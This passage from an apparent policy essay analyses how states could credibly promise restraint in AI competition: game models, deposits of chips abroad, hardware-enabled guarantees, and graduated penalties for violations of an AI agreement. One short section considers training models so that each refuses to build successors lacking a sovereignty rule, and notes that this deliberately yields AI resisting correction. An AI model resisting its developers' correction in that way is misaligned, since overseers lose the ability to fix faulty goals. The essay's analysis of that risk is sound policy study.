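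Complying with an AI limit can itself shift power. Powell discusses bargaining over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where any concession weakens the state that makes it. In Fearon's model of this situation, the two sides never fight as long as each concession shifts power only slightly, but war becomes possible when a single step shifts it a lot. That is a reason to divide compliance into small steps. However, the weaker state in the model keeps conceding even when the steps are small, so it could become helpless without a war.

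### The game in *Demonstrating Restraint*

Patell and Guest (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their concern is American security, since an adversary that expects trampling might start a preventive war. The promise would have to cover private developers too, since Chinese military researchers, for instance, have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

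Patell and Guest identify two problems. In the power shift problem, a penalty that would restrain a state today means little once AI has transformed its position. A deposit that looks enormous now might be trivial to a state that AI has made many times richer, and foreign disapproval matters less to a country that no longer needs partners. In the type shift problem, the state's intentions change. A new government may be more aggressive, or the same officials may come to want domination once it is within reach. No official has ever held such power, so a good record is weak evidence of how anyone would use it.

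Their model has two states, one leading in AI and one lagging, which move in this order:

1. Chance decides whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. Only the leading state knows which, though both know the odds. It then sends a signal that carries a cost, m.
2. The lagging state sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If there is no attack, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and either exploits it or leaves it unused.

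If the leading state exploits the lagging state, the lagging state loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leading state gains V_D from exploitation, and a restrained one gains nothing. Peace is worth zero to both states. The table shows an aggressive leading state's payoffs under the four kinds of costly signal. A restrained state's payoffs are the same, but with V_D equal to zero.

| Kind of cost | Lagging state attacks | Leading state exploits | Leading state leaves the advantage unused |
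|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Installment | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Reducible | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

Suppose an aggressive state would gain 80 by exploiting a state that holds back on AI, but promises not to. If it accepts a penalty of 50 for breaking that promise, it would still gain 30 by breaking it. With a penalty of 90, it would lose 10, so it keeps the promise. The promise is therefore believable only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the gain from exploitation, V_D.

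Both kinds of leading state would accept the penalty of 90, because refusing it brings on a war, so the lagging state cannot tell from the pledge which kind it faces. The pledge works only because the penalty is large enough to restrain even an aggressive state. Patell and Guest doubt that public opinion could produce a penalty that large.

In one variation, a pledge does expose the aggressive state. Here, an aggressive state also expects a loss if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival will catch up. If that loss is at least 30 and the penalty is at least 110, the aggressive state would rather fight at once than make the pledge. The lagging state therefore learns that its rival is aggressive only when war begins.

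Sunk costs cannot show that a state is sincere, because an insincere state would again spend more than a sincere one. A restrained state would spend up to 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 110 because it would also gain 80. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A reducible cost, such as a deposit, can work if it is at least V_D, and it does not depend on voters or foreign opinion to impose it.

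### How much reassurance is enough

Waiting can be better for the lagging state than preventive war even if it sees some chance of being exploited. If it would lose 30 from war and 100 from exploitation, waiting is better as long as it puts the chance of exploitation below 0.3. In general, the threshold is c/V_B, the loss from war divided by the loss from exploitation.

Patell and Guest derive this threshold for a leading state that starts out restrained and may turn aggressive. They assume that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage, but a large enough penalty would stop it. The danger is that the state's ambitions change and it expects to gain more from domination than it would lose from the penalty. For example, a penalty of 90 would restrain a government that expected to gain 80 from domination, but not a successor that expected to gain 150.

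The basic model also assumes a decisive advantage. But an adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to exploit other states. The chance of exploitation is the chance of a decisive advantage multiplied by the chance that its holder would use it to exploit others. Here is what the lagging state would do at a threshold of 0.3.

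| Chance of a decisive advantage | If it puts hostile intent at 0.8 | If it puts hostile intent at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20, so it waits | 0.125, so it waits |
| 0.5 | 0.40, so it attacks | 0.25, so it waits |
| 0.9 | 0.72, so it attacks | 0.45, so it attacks |

In the middle row, lowering the perceived chance of hostile intent from 0.8 to 0.5 prevents a war, even though the lagging state still thinks the leader is as likely as not to be hostile. In the other two rows, the same reassurance changes nothing. The promise may not have to last forever, since an adversary that expects to catch up within ten years only needs to believe it for that long.

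The threshold also depends on what the lagging state could do instead of waiting. If its only alternative were a war that might turn nuclear, with a loss of 90, it would wait until the chance of exploitation reached 0.9. If it could stop the leader's project with a covert cyberattack, with a loss of 5, it would act once that chance exceeded 0.05. So the easier sabotage looks, the more reassurance the leading state must provide. The same reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to abandon an AI limit and resume its own programme, which could also harm it much less than a war.

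### Chips held abroad and automatic penalties

With an ordinary deposit, a state can wait until it gets its property back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that never has to be returned. The United States would put a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them over the internet to train and run models. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

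This solves the problem of the return date, but two others remain. A country enriched by AI might not mind losing the chips, so the deposit would have to grow with its economy. And a state strong enough to overpower its rival might take the chips back from the host by force. If the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the aggressor would have to strike the host and the rival at once, which is harder. The deposit would restrain the aggressor most if the AI systems needed for the attack ran on those chips. If the United States could attack without them, it would lose only what they cost.

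Automatic degradation is a penalty that needs no foreign host. If sensors detected an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation, the system would lock or destroy important American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, which also took effect unless someone stopped it.

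A false alarm would do far more damage here than with sanctions. A rival that could fake the evidence of a strike could disable American defences and then attack. An override would reduce that danger, but a government that had already decided on a first strike would use the override too. Automatic penalties therefore look like a poor choice for anything a country needs for its defence.

### Removing the option to exploit

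To deter exploitation, a penalty has to outweigh the gain from domination, and nobody can estimate that gain. Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make exploitation difficult or impossible no matter how much a government wanted it.

One way to make this promise is to write it into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI to behave. A specification could require American models to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. Even a rule that officials could get around would give other countries some evidence of American intentions, particularly if the government had to announce any change to it. A full guarantee would require models that refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, no matter who gave the order.

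Developers cannot yet train models to reliably refuse to help exploit a state that holds back on AI, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A model that would not plan an attack might still help to invent a missile defence that protected the attacker from retaliation. Blocking all such research would make AI much less useful.

AI systems also help to build their successors, so for the guarantee to last, each model would have to refuse to work on a new one that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest point out that this could be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but this scheme would deliberately produce systems that resist one kind of correction. The same technique could entrench a malicious rule as easily as a good one.

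Weapons could also be built to fire only in response to an attack, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s under the name "active shields". Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these don't stop a government from firing them. An active shield would have to detect attacks itself, even though its owner would have reason to fake evidence of an attack and an enemy to hide a real one.

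A limit on where a weapon can operate is simpler, since the weapon only has to detect its own position. Patell and Guest imagine a nuclear-armed Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But that missile could not be used to retaliate either, so location limits make more sense for drones and other weapons that a country does not rely on for nuclear deterrence. The limits would also have to cover most of the arsenal, or the country could attack with the rest.

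### Legislative control of first strikes

Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state. A president who ignored such a law would suffer more political damage than one who broke a promise. American law already requires presidents to report military action within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. But the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities", and the first Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

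An attack with advanced AI could escape congressional oversight even more easily. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and end within hours. Covert operations could also escape full oversight, because as of December 2025 a president could limit notice of them to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, and could sometimes delay even that. Patell and Guest suggest setting fixed deadlines for notice and notifying more committees.

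New controls can also cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for weapons designed by AI, adversaries might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready. A rule on first strikes that covered every kind of weapon would reveal less.

### Keeping capabilities balanced

A leading state can also promise not to get too far ahead. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that could enforce such a promise. Each chip would have a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that could report what the chip was doing and block forbidden uses.

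These chips could cap the size of training runs, or block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with other states. They could also give each bloc of countries a veto over the other, by making much of each bloc's computing power depend on a licence from the other bloc. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the veto to be used often. It is meant to let a lagging state demand a slowdown or a share of the technology while that state still has some influence.

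They contrast these balance guarantees with sovereignty guarantees, under which a state develops AI freely but promises not to build anything that threatens other countries' nuclear deterrents. Leading states would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it lets them keep their lead, but lagging states have good reason to refuse one. Negotiators can list the threatening technologies they already know about, such as advanced missile defence, but AI may produce others that nobody foresaw, and by then the lagging state would be too weak to bargain over them. A sovereignty guarantee leaves the commitment problem unsolved because it allows the shift in power that a balance guarantee is meant to prevent.

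Balance guarantees have their own weaknesses. A cap on computing power does not stop better training methods, and a state with more chips can use more AI systems to look for them. Manufacturing would also need close supervision. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one compromised device. The designers of these chips think the technology could take several years to develop.

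The table shows what the lagging state would have to check and how a later government or a new generation of AI could defeat each device.

| Device | What the lagging state must check | How the leading state could escape later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held abroad | Whether the leading state could manage without them | Build more chips at home, or accept the loss once it is richer |
| Automatic penalties | Whether the trigger works and covers the assets that matter | Build new AI systems or weapons outside the scheme |
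| Sovereignty rules in models | Whether every powerful model has the rule, and whether secret models exist | Retrain a model, or use it to build a successor without the rule |
| Defence-only weapons | Whether most of the arsenal has the limits, and whether anyone has altered them | Build replacements without them |
| Legislative control | Whether covert operations obey a law that is itself public | Repeal the law or reinterpret it |
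| Chip-level balance | Whether anyone has tampered with chips or stockpiled unrestricted ones | Pull ahead through better methods on the same chips |

Holding chips abroad is the easiest of these methods to try soon, because the host can count the chips and the owner can keep using them. But the deposit deters a government only if losing the chips would matter to it. The two foreclosure methods avoid this problem in theory, but they would be much harder to verify, because the lagging state would have to be sure that no unrestricted model or weapon exists anywhere.

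### Mazarr's case for restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, doubts that a decisive advantage will arrive suddenly enough to make such devices necessary. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. He argues that scientists will still have to test what AI discovers, and that factories will still have to build what it designs.

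Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This reverses MAIM, under which each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. He also proposes that the two countries show restraint in using new AI capabilities and work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. The rest of his strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, makes each side less dependent on the other's word. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would disperse, hide and defend its data centres, protect its infrastructure, and keep the ability to retaliate against any attack. In the game, most of these measures lower the chance that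 anyone gains a decisive advantage, so the promise only has to address the remaining suspicion.

A pledge not to attack AI projects would conflict with any agreement that relied on sabotage to punish violations. Negotiators would have to exempt confirmed violations from the pledge and specify who confirms them. A coercing state could abuse this exemption, so the target would still have some doubt about the pledge.

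### The objection that no such promise can be trusted

Five months before Mazarr's essay, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to earlier critics of MAIM by arguing that states cannot trust a rival to hold superintelligence and not use it against them. They wrote that an American assurance of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to dominance is AI research that runs without human involvement, which could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. In their view, a state cannot base its security on the hope that this will not happen.

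Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately. Patell and Guest's model partly supports this reply, since the lagging state can decide to wait while it is still quite suspicious. But Hendrycks and Khoja are describing the bottom row of the earlier table, where a decisive advantage is nearly certain. In that case, the lagging state would have to put the chance of hostile intent at about a third or lower before waiting made sense.

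Hendrycks and Khoja add that the leading state may lose control of its own AI, a danger the game leaves out. Its intentions would then hardly matter, and even its allies would have reason to worry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard this as the risk that sets an AI race apart from earlier arms races. A government cannot promise that an AI it does not control will not exploit its neighbours, so a lagging state with this fear would need evidence about the AI's safety as well as assurances about the government.

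The two sides also disagree about whether states should protect their AI projects. Mazarr wants states to defend and disperse their data centres, so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and would treat a state as hostile if it hardened its projects and refused inspections. If Beijing shared their view, protecting American data centres would make it more suspicious, while also making an attack less likely to succeed.

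### Which assumptions decide between them

The disagreement depends most on how quickly a lead could grow. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), give three reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. Progress may be steady enough for rivals to keep up, spies may steal the leading models, and nuclear forces may survive an AI-enabled attack. They estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in April 2025. But a gap of that length could matter much more if progress speeds up. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that tenfold pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

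Rendall and colleagues also suggest that the cycle in which AI improves AI may already have begun, since AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. That weakens the case for relying on a gradual transition, though it does not show that one country would pull decisively ahead. Mazarr's view will look more plausible if, as AI takes over more of the research, the leading company's rivals stay only a few months behind and the gap in ability does not widen, while a widening gap would make Hendrycks and Khoja's view more plausible.

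Nuclear deterrence matters nearly as much. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a state that had fallen far behind in AI could still punish an attempt to destroy it, so a promise not to attack it would remain enforceable. But the leader could still use its wealth and technology to extract concessions, and Fearon's declining state fears that kind of future peace.

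How much reassurance the lagging state needs also depends on whether it can stop the leader's project. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of sites involved without using nuclear weapons. If so, attacking is such a drastic step that a moderately suspicious state will wait. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think today's projects are highly vulnerable to sabotage. In that case, even a small chance of exploitation could provoke an attack, and reassurance would have to be far stronger. For now, Rendall and colleagues judge that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that China does not yet appear determined to race towards it.

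A promise of restraint is still worth making because it may persuade an undecided state to hold back. But the promise is least reliable when the leading state looks likely to gain a decisive advantage, which is also when the lagging state most needs it. An AI agreement should therefore aim to stop either side from gaining that advantage, through verified limits on both. Those limits need to start while the lagging state can still respond to a breach, since its ability to respond makes the leading state's other promises enforceable.

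## Setting responses that rise and fall with the violation

An AI agreement will have violations even if every government that signs it means to comply. A company will file a declaration late, a clerk will count a shipment of chips twice, and a sensor will flag an ordinary computing job as a banned one. Now and then a government will cheat. A graduated response starts with a small penalty, raises it for serious or repeated violations, and lowers it when the violator corrects the problem.

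### What a single severe penalty does

Suppose a state would lose all its chip imports for any violation of the agreement. Even a state that tries to comply can make mistakes, so it would face a real chance of punishment and have less reason to sign.

A uniform penalty also gives a state already in violation no reason to stop. If a late declaration brings the same penalty as a banned training run, a state that has missed the deadline faces no further penalty for training the model. Suppose finishing the run is worth 20 to the state and the penalty is 100. If the penalty is the same either way, the state finishes. If stopping reduces the penalty to 30, the state gives up 20 to avoid 70, so it stops. Economists call this incentive to stop at a lesser violation marginal deterrence.

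Severe penalties can also lower r, the chance of punishment after defiance. Few governments would cut off a major trading partner for filing a form late. A state that has seen several violations go unpunished may doubt that anyone would punish a serious one.

Aarne and Petrie model this kind of brittle agreement, in which discovering any violation ends the deal and starts an unrestricted race. They acknowledge that real misconduct ranges from refusing one inspection to training a banned model in a secret data centre. They also think a violator might win back trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a while.

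### How often an alarm is wrong

Suppose inspectors audit 2,000 data centres, and 1 percent of them are breaking the rules. The inspectors' tests flag 90 percent of the violators and mistakenly flag 5 percent of the sites that comply.

| Sites | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violating | 20 | 18 |
| Complying | 1,980 | 99 |
| All | 2,000 | 117 |

Only 18 of the 117 alarms are real, so a coercer that punished after every alarm would punish an innocent site more than five times out of six.

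These tests are already good, though better ones would help. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, proposed goals in 1977 for detection and false-alarm rates that were close to the 90 and 5 percent used here.

A second test with the same error rates would again flag about 16 of the 18 real violations but only 5 of the 99 false alarms, so about 77 percent of the sites flagged twice would be violators. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons. If an unusual cooling system caused a false reading on one power meter, it will probably do the same on another. Inspectors should follow up a remote measurement with a different kind of check, such as a visit or staff interviews.

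Officials' prior beliefs also affect how convincing an alarm looks. If they assume that 20 percent of sites are cheating, the same alarm seems 82 percent likely to be real. Two governments can therefore disagree in good faith about the same evidence.

For these reasons, the first response to most alarms should be a request for an explanation, followed by an inspection if the answer is unsatisfactory. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend much the same order. After asking for clarification, they would concentrate inspections on the suspicious site, and only then use more intrusive methods, such as letting foreign inspectors read a developer's code. A focused investigation is a nuisance for the state under suspicion, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order. Baker and colleagues also favour a permanent commission of experts to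 resolve ambiguities, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 for their first arms control agreements.

The commission could also watch for patterns. A state with 100 compliant sites should expect about five false alarms. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proposes a strategy that forgives apparent violations until they are clearly more frequent than errors would explain. Under that strategy, ten alarms from 100 sites would be too many. But a state that knows this can hide a few deliberate violations among the expected errors. Counting alarms is reasonable for paperwork, but inspectors would still have to check every sign of a banned training run.

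### How much forgiveness is safe

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (keeps the agreement) or defects (breaks it). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. When they play repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep both cooperating.

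The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. It works badly when players make mistakes. If one player defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the cycle continues. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that even a tiny error rate badly damages cooperation. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose at random, instead of the 3 they would get without errors.

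Generous tit-for-tat always rewards cooperation but forgives some defections. Let g be the share it forgives. A rival that defects once gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If it then returns to cooperating, it faces retaliation in the next round with probability 1 − g and gets 0 instead of 3. A single defection is therefore not worthwhile as long as

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, which means g ≤ 1/3

A rival that defects in every round averages 5g + (1 − g), which is less than 3 if g is below one half. The stricter limit on g is one third, so a player can forgive at most about one defection in three and still deter exploitation. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses this version, which retaliates against two-thirds of defections. At that rate, an accidental defection leads on average to only two more before the players return to cooperation.

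Nowak and Sigmund found in 1992 that this level of generosity won when many strategies competed in a computer simulation with errors. But Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, arranged the players on a grid, where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful, and the best rate of forgiveness rose to two-thirds. The best rate therefore depends on the setting, but some generosity seems to help people too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors reduced cooperation with a partner who matched each move exactly, and that a slightly more generous partner could overcome the damage.

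Another remedy is contrition, in which a player that defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. Boerlijst and colleagues found that this works well after accidental defections but fails when a player wrongly believes that the other has defected. The accused player doesn't think it has done anything wrong, so it treats the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. A false alarm at a data centre creates the same misunderstanding, so contrition cannot replace inspection.

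The limit of one third also assumes that the game continues indefinitely, that the stakes stay the same, and that a player can always retaliate. If the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, the limit would fall to about 26 percent. The limit also falls as the payoff from defecting alone rises. If that payoff were 6 instead of 5, the gain of 3 would equal the most that a round of retaliation could take away, so any forgiveness would be unsafe. Above 6, even certain retaliation would not deter a single defection.

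An AI breakthrough that gave one state a decisive strategic advantage would be worth far more than a payoff of 6. It would also end the game, because the other state could no longer retaliate. Generosity therefore makes sense for violations such as late forms and miscounted chips, whose damage the parties can repair, but not for a training run that might produce such a breakthrough.

### Small fines for shared forests and water

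The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have. One was graduated sanctions, meaning that penalties were usually small for a first offense but could become severe for persistent offenders.

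In one Japanese village, guards caught several households cutting poles in the common forest before the season opened. They needed the poles to save their vegetable crops, and the headman had set the opening date too late. The village asked them for a small donation to its school instead of the usual fine.

Ostrom thought such light penalties worked because most people will obey a rule if they believe others are obeying it too. A small fine reassures the offender that the guards are paying attention, so others are not getting away with it either. A ruinous fine for someone in trouble might cause only resentment.

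Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found Ostrom's principles well supported overall. It is harder to say how much graduated sanctions contribute by themselves, since the same communities also had clear boundaries, good monitoring and easy ways to settle disputes. They also had time to start with a warning, because a farmer who steals water for one night does not gain control of the river.

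### How the ozone treaty handled Russia

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, applies graduated responses to governments. Under a procedure its members adopted in 1992, a government can report itself or another government, and the treaty's secretariat can also raise a case. A committee of ten governments looks for a solution and recommends measures to the full membership. The members can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend treaty rights, including rights to trade in the chemicals.

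Russia was due to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals involved, by the start of 1996. In May 1995, with its economy in collapse, it announced that it could not meet the deadline and asked for more time. The committee treated this as Russia reporting itself. That December the members recommended international aid, on condition that Russia supplied data and kept working with the committee. They also restricted its exports of the chemicals, mostly to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the restrictions, but the other members adopted the decision anyway.

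The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, provided about $60 million to help Russian companies switch to other chemicals. Ten governments later helped pay to close the factories that made CFCs, and production stopped in December 2000, nearly five years late. By 2002 the members considered Russia back in compliance.

The political scientist David Victor attributes much of the procedure's influence to the fact that aid depended on the committee's approval, so Russia could lose the money by refusing to cooperate. Russian demand for CFCs had also fallen with the rest of the economy, so the procedure does not deserve all the credit. Still, expelling Russia or cutting off its trade would have left the factories running with nobody inspecting their records.

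The procedure is much weaker against violations that nobody reports. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Official data had shown no such production. The emissions fell after the discovery, but the discovery came from atmospheric measurements rather than the treaty's reporting system.

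Russia wanted to comply with the ozone agreement but lacked the money. A state that breaks an AI agreement may be rich and want the banned system very much, in which case aid will not change its mind. The ozone procedure gives an accused government three months to reply, and five more years of Russian CFCs did limited harm, but a banned AI project could be finished long before the reply arrived.

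### A ladder for AI violations

The table gives possible responses to four violations of an AI agreement. It assumes an inspectorate with its own staff, an independent technical panel, and a governing council of member states. The time periods are illustrative.

| Violation | Evidence required | Who decides | Response | Time to correct | When the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late declaration | The registry shows a missed deadline | Inspectorate staff | A reminder and technical help, then extra routine visits | 30 days | Automatically, once the declaration matches a count on site |
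| Unexplained chips | Sales records and chip counts disagree, and a second method confirms it | Technical panel | Seals on the chips and a hold on the same number of new deliveries | 5 days to explain, then 14 to bring the chips under monitoring | As soon as inspectors have accounted for the chips |
| Blocked inspection | A signed record that guards turned away authorised inspectors | Technical panel, unless the council overrules it | A halt to all chip deliveries and a shutdown of the site | 24 hours | When inspectors finish and find nothing, though extra visits continue for six months |
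| Banned training run | Two independent kinds of evidence, such as network data and a visit | Technical panel for a pause, and the council, without the accused state, for penalties | An immediate pause, then loss of the chips involved and trade sanctions | Hours to stop, then 30 days to surrender the chips and the model | In stages, over two years of clean inspections |

The lowest level of response needs no proof of bad intent, and it will apply to many cases. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. If the agreement punished every unexplained chip severely from the first day, it would probably punish a great deal of bad bookkeeping, and owners would have good reason not to report such chips. An amnesty during the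 first few months would resolve many of these cases.

For more serious accusations, the panel needs evidence from different sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several, including cameras and chip counts in data centres, interviews, and whistleblowers. Inspectors can also rerun some of the computing jobs in a site's log to check whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to have trained a banned model.

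Blocking an inspection is a violation in itself, whatever is inside the building. Otherwise a state could avoid the penalty for a banned run by refusing entry. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council has called for the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention works more like snapback, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No state had requested such an inspection by 2025, so nobody knows how well the rule would work in a real dispute.

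Some responses could be built into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the digital licences that let chips run, or having chips switch themselves off when they exceed a limit. These penalties are easy to reverse, and easy to scale because the panel could switch off the chips at one site and leave the rest of the country's running.

Each penalty in the table ends when inspectors confirm a particular fact, so the target does not have to wait for its rivals to vote for relief. The exception is the penalty for a completed training run, which has to end after a period of good behaviour because nobody can prove that every copy of the model is gone.

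A state might also try to gain an advantage through many small violations, each too minor to matter on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, when evidence is repeatedly ambiguous. A simpler rule would raise the response one step after a state's third violation in a year.

### When speed comes first

Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They based the five-day limit on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten, and they accept that even five may be too long. With another 24 hours to open the site, at least six days could pass before inspectors got in. A cluster of about 5,000 Nvidia H200 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, in that time. A cluster of 100,000 could do it in about seven hours. Inspectors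 already stationed at a declared data centre might notice sooner, but a training run at a hidden one could continue for the full six days.

A better deadline would depend on how quickly a violation could become irreversible. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, explains that nuclear inspectors aim to detect missing material within the minimum time needed to make a bomb from it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The deadline for halting a suspected training run should likewise depend on how many chips could be involved, and for the largest clusters it would be hours.

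No investigation can establish guilt that quickly, so the agreement should separate stopping a run from punishing the violation. Baker and colleagues would allow inspectors, in extreme cases, to demand that a state turn off some or all of its AI data centres while they investigate. In the earlier example, pausing every flagged site would interrupt 5.5 innocent sites for each guilty one. That is justified if letting a banned run finish would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as pausing an innocent site for a few days, which seems likely for a very large run. A flag alone would rarely justify sabotage or an air strike, which nobody can undo if the alarm is false.

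Scher and colleagues allow a state to take such action by itself on "credible evidence", with the council reviewing it afterwards. They usefully require the attacking state to publish the conditions under which it will stop. But one government could still attack the target's data centres based on its own reading of a single alarm. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent source before any use of force would reduce that danger, though it would add some delay.

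A rival could also abuse pauses by raising false alarms to slow a competitor down. Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and a similar limit could apply to pauses. The accusing state could also put up a deposit that compensates the owner if inspectors find nothing.

Delayed responses can tempt a state to cheat, because every week that the others spend asking for explanations adds to its head start. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, a state values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the value of the agreement and sees a 10 percent chance that a race would end in catastrophe for everyone. It will cheat only if it thinks its head start would give it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If it values winning at twice the agreement, that threshold falls to 56 percent.

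If one banned training run could produce a decisive advantage, even a quick pause might come too late. The ceiling on training should therefore be low enough that a state would need several violations, or one very long one, to gain that advantage. As training methods improve, the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling or shortening the deadlines.

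## Giving the target a way to back down

A state that halts a banned training run may escape further penalties, but its leader still has to explain why it backed down. Complying with a public threat can look like surrender, and some leaders will accept a good deal of punishment to avoid that, even if they would have stopped the run with nobody watching.

### What a leader loses by giving in

In the compliance condition, k covers everything the target loses by complying, including political losses. In the earlier example's original posture, complying reduced the expected punishment by 70, so a state that would lose only 30 in research complies. If giving in publicly would also do 45 of political damage to its leader, k rises to 75 and the state refuses, even though it believes the threat and the promise as much as before. An off-ramp is a way of backing down that keeps this political damage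 bearable.

Voters may punish a leader who vowed never to yield and then did. Rivals inside the government can be more dangerous. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, two years after he withdrew the missiles from Cuba, and listed Cuba among their complaints. Foreign governments may also conclude that pressure works and apply more of it.

Japan faced several of these costs at once. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might become involved in a war over Taiwan. China put pressure on Japanese tourism and other businesses that depend on Chinese customers, but Japan did not retract her remarks. The Strategist's *Beijing pressured Japan over Taiwan. It only strengthened Tokyo’s resolve* argues that backing down would have done far more harm to Japan's alliances, its reputation and Takaichi's standing at home. Japan would also have had to retract the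 remarks in public, whereas a country told to pause a training run could more easily comply quietly.

The political scientist Alexander George studied coercive diplomacy, meaning compellence that stops short of war. In *Forceful Persuasion* (1991), he distinguished demands to stop an action from harder demands to reverse it or to change the opponent's government. George thought a coercer should leave its opponent a way out compatible with the opponent's basic interests. A government can present stopping as its own decision, for instance by announcing that a training run has served its purpose. Handing over a finished model would be much harder to present that way. George's work also shows the difficulty with ultimatums, which combine a specific demand, a deadline and a threat. The target can see from a specific demand what will satisfy the coercer, but meeting a public deadline looks like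 obeying an order.

The game theorist Barry O'Neill examined the symbolic side of such disputes in *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999). *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) cites his view that what matters is whether a state sees its honour as challenged, whatever the coercer intended. O'Neill interpreted Britain's seizure of American sailors before the War of 1812 as a symbolic denial of American sovereignty. Foreign inspectors might cause similar offence by entering a national laboratory, even if they found nothing. Inspecting comparable sites in both countries on the same day would make the visit look less like an occupation.

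### When force stiffens resistance

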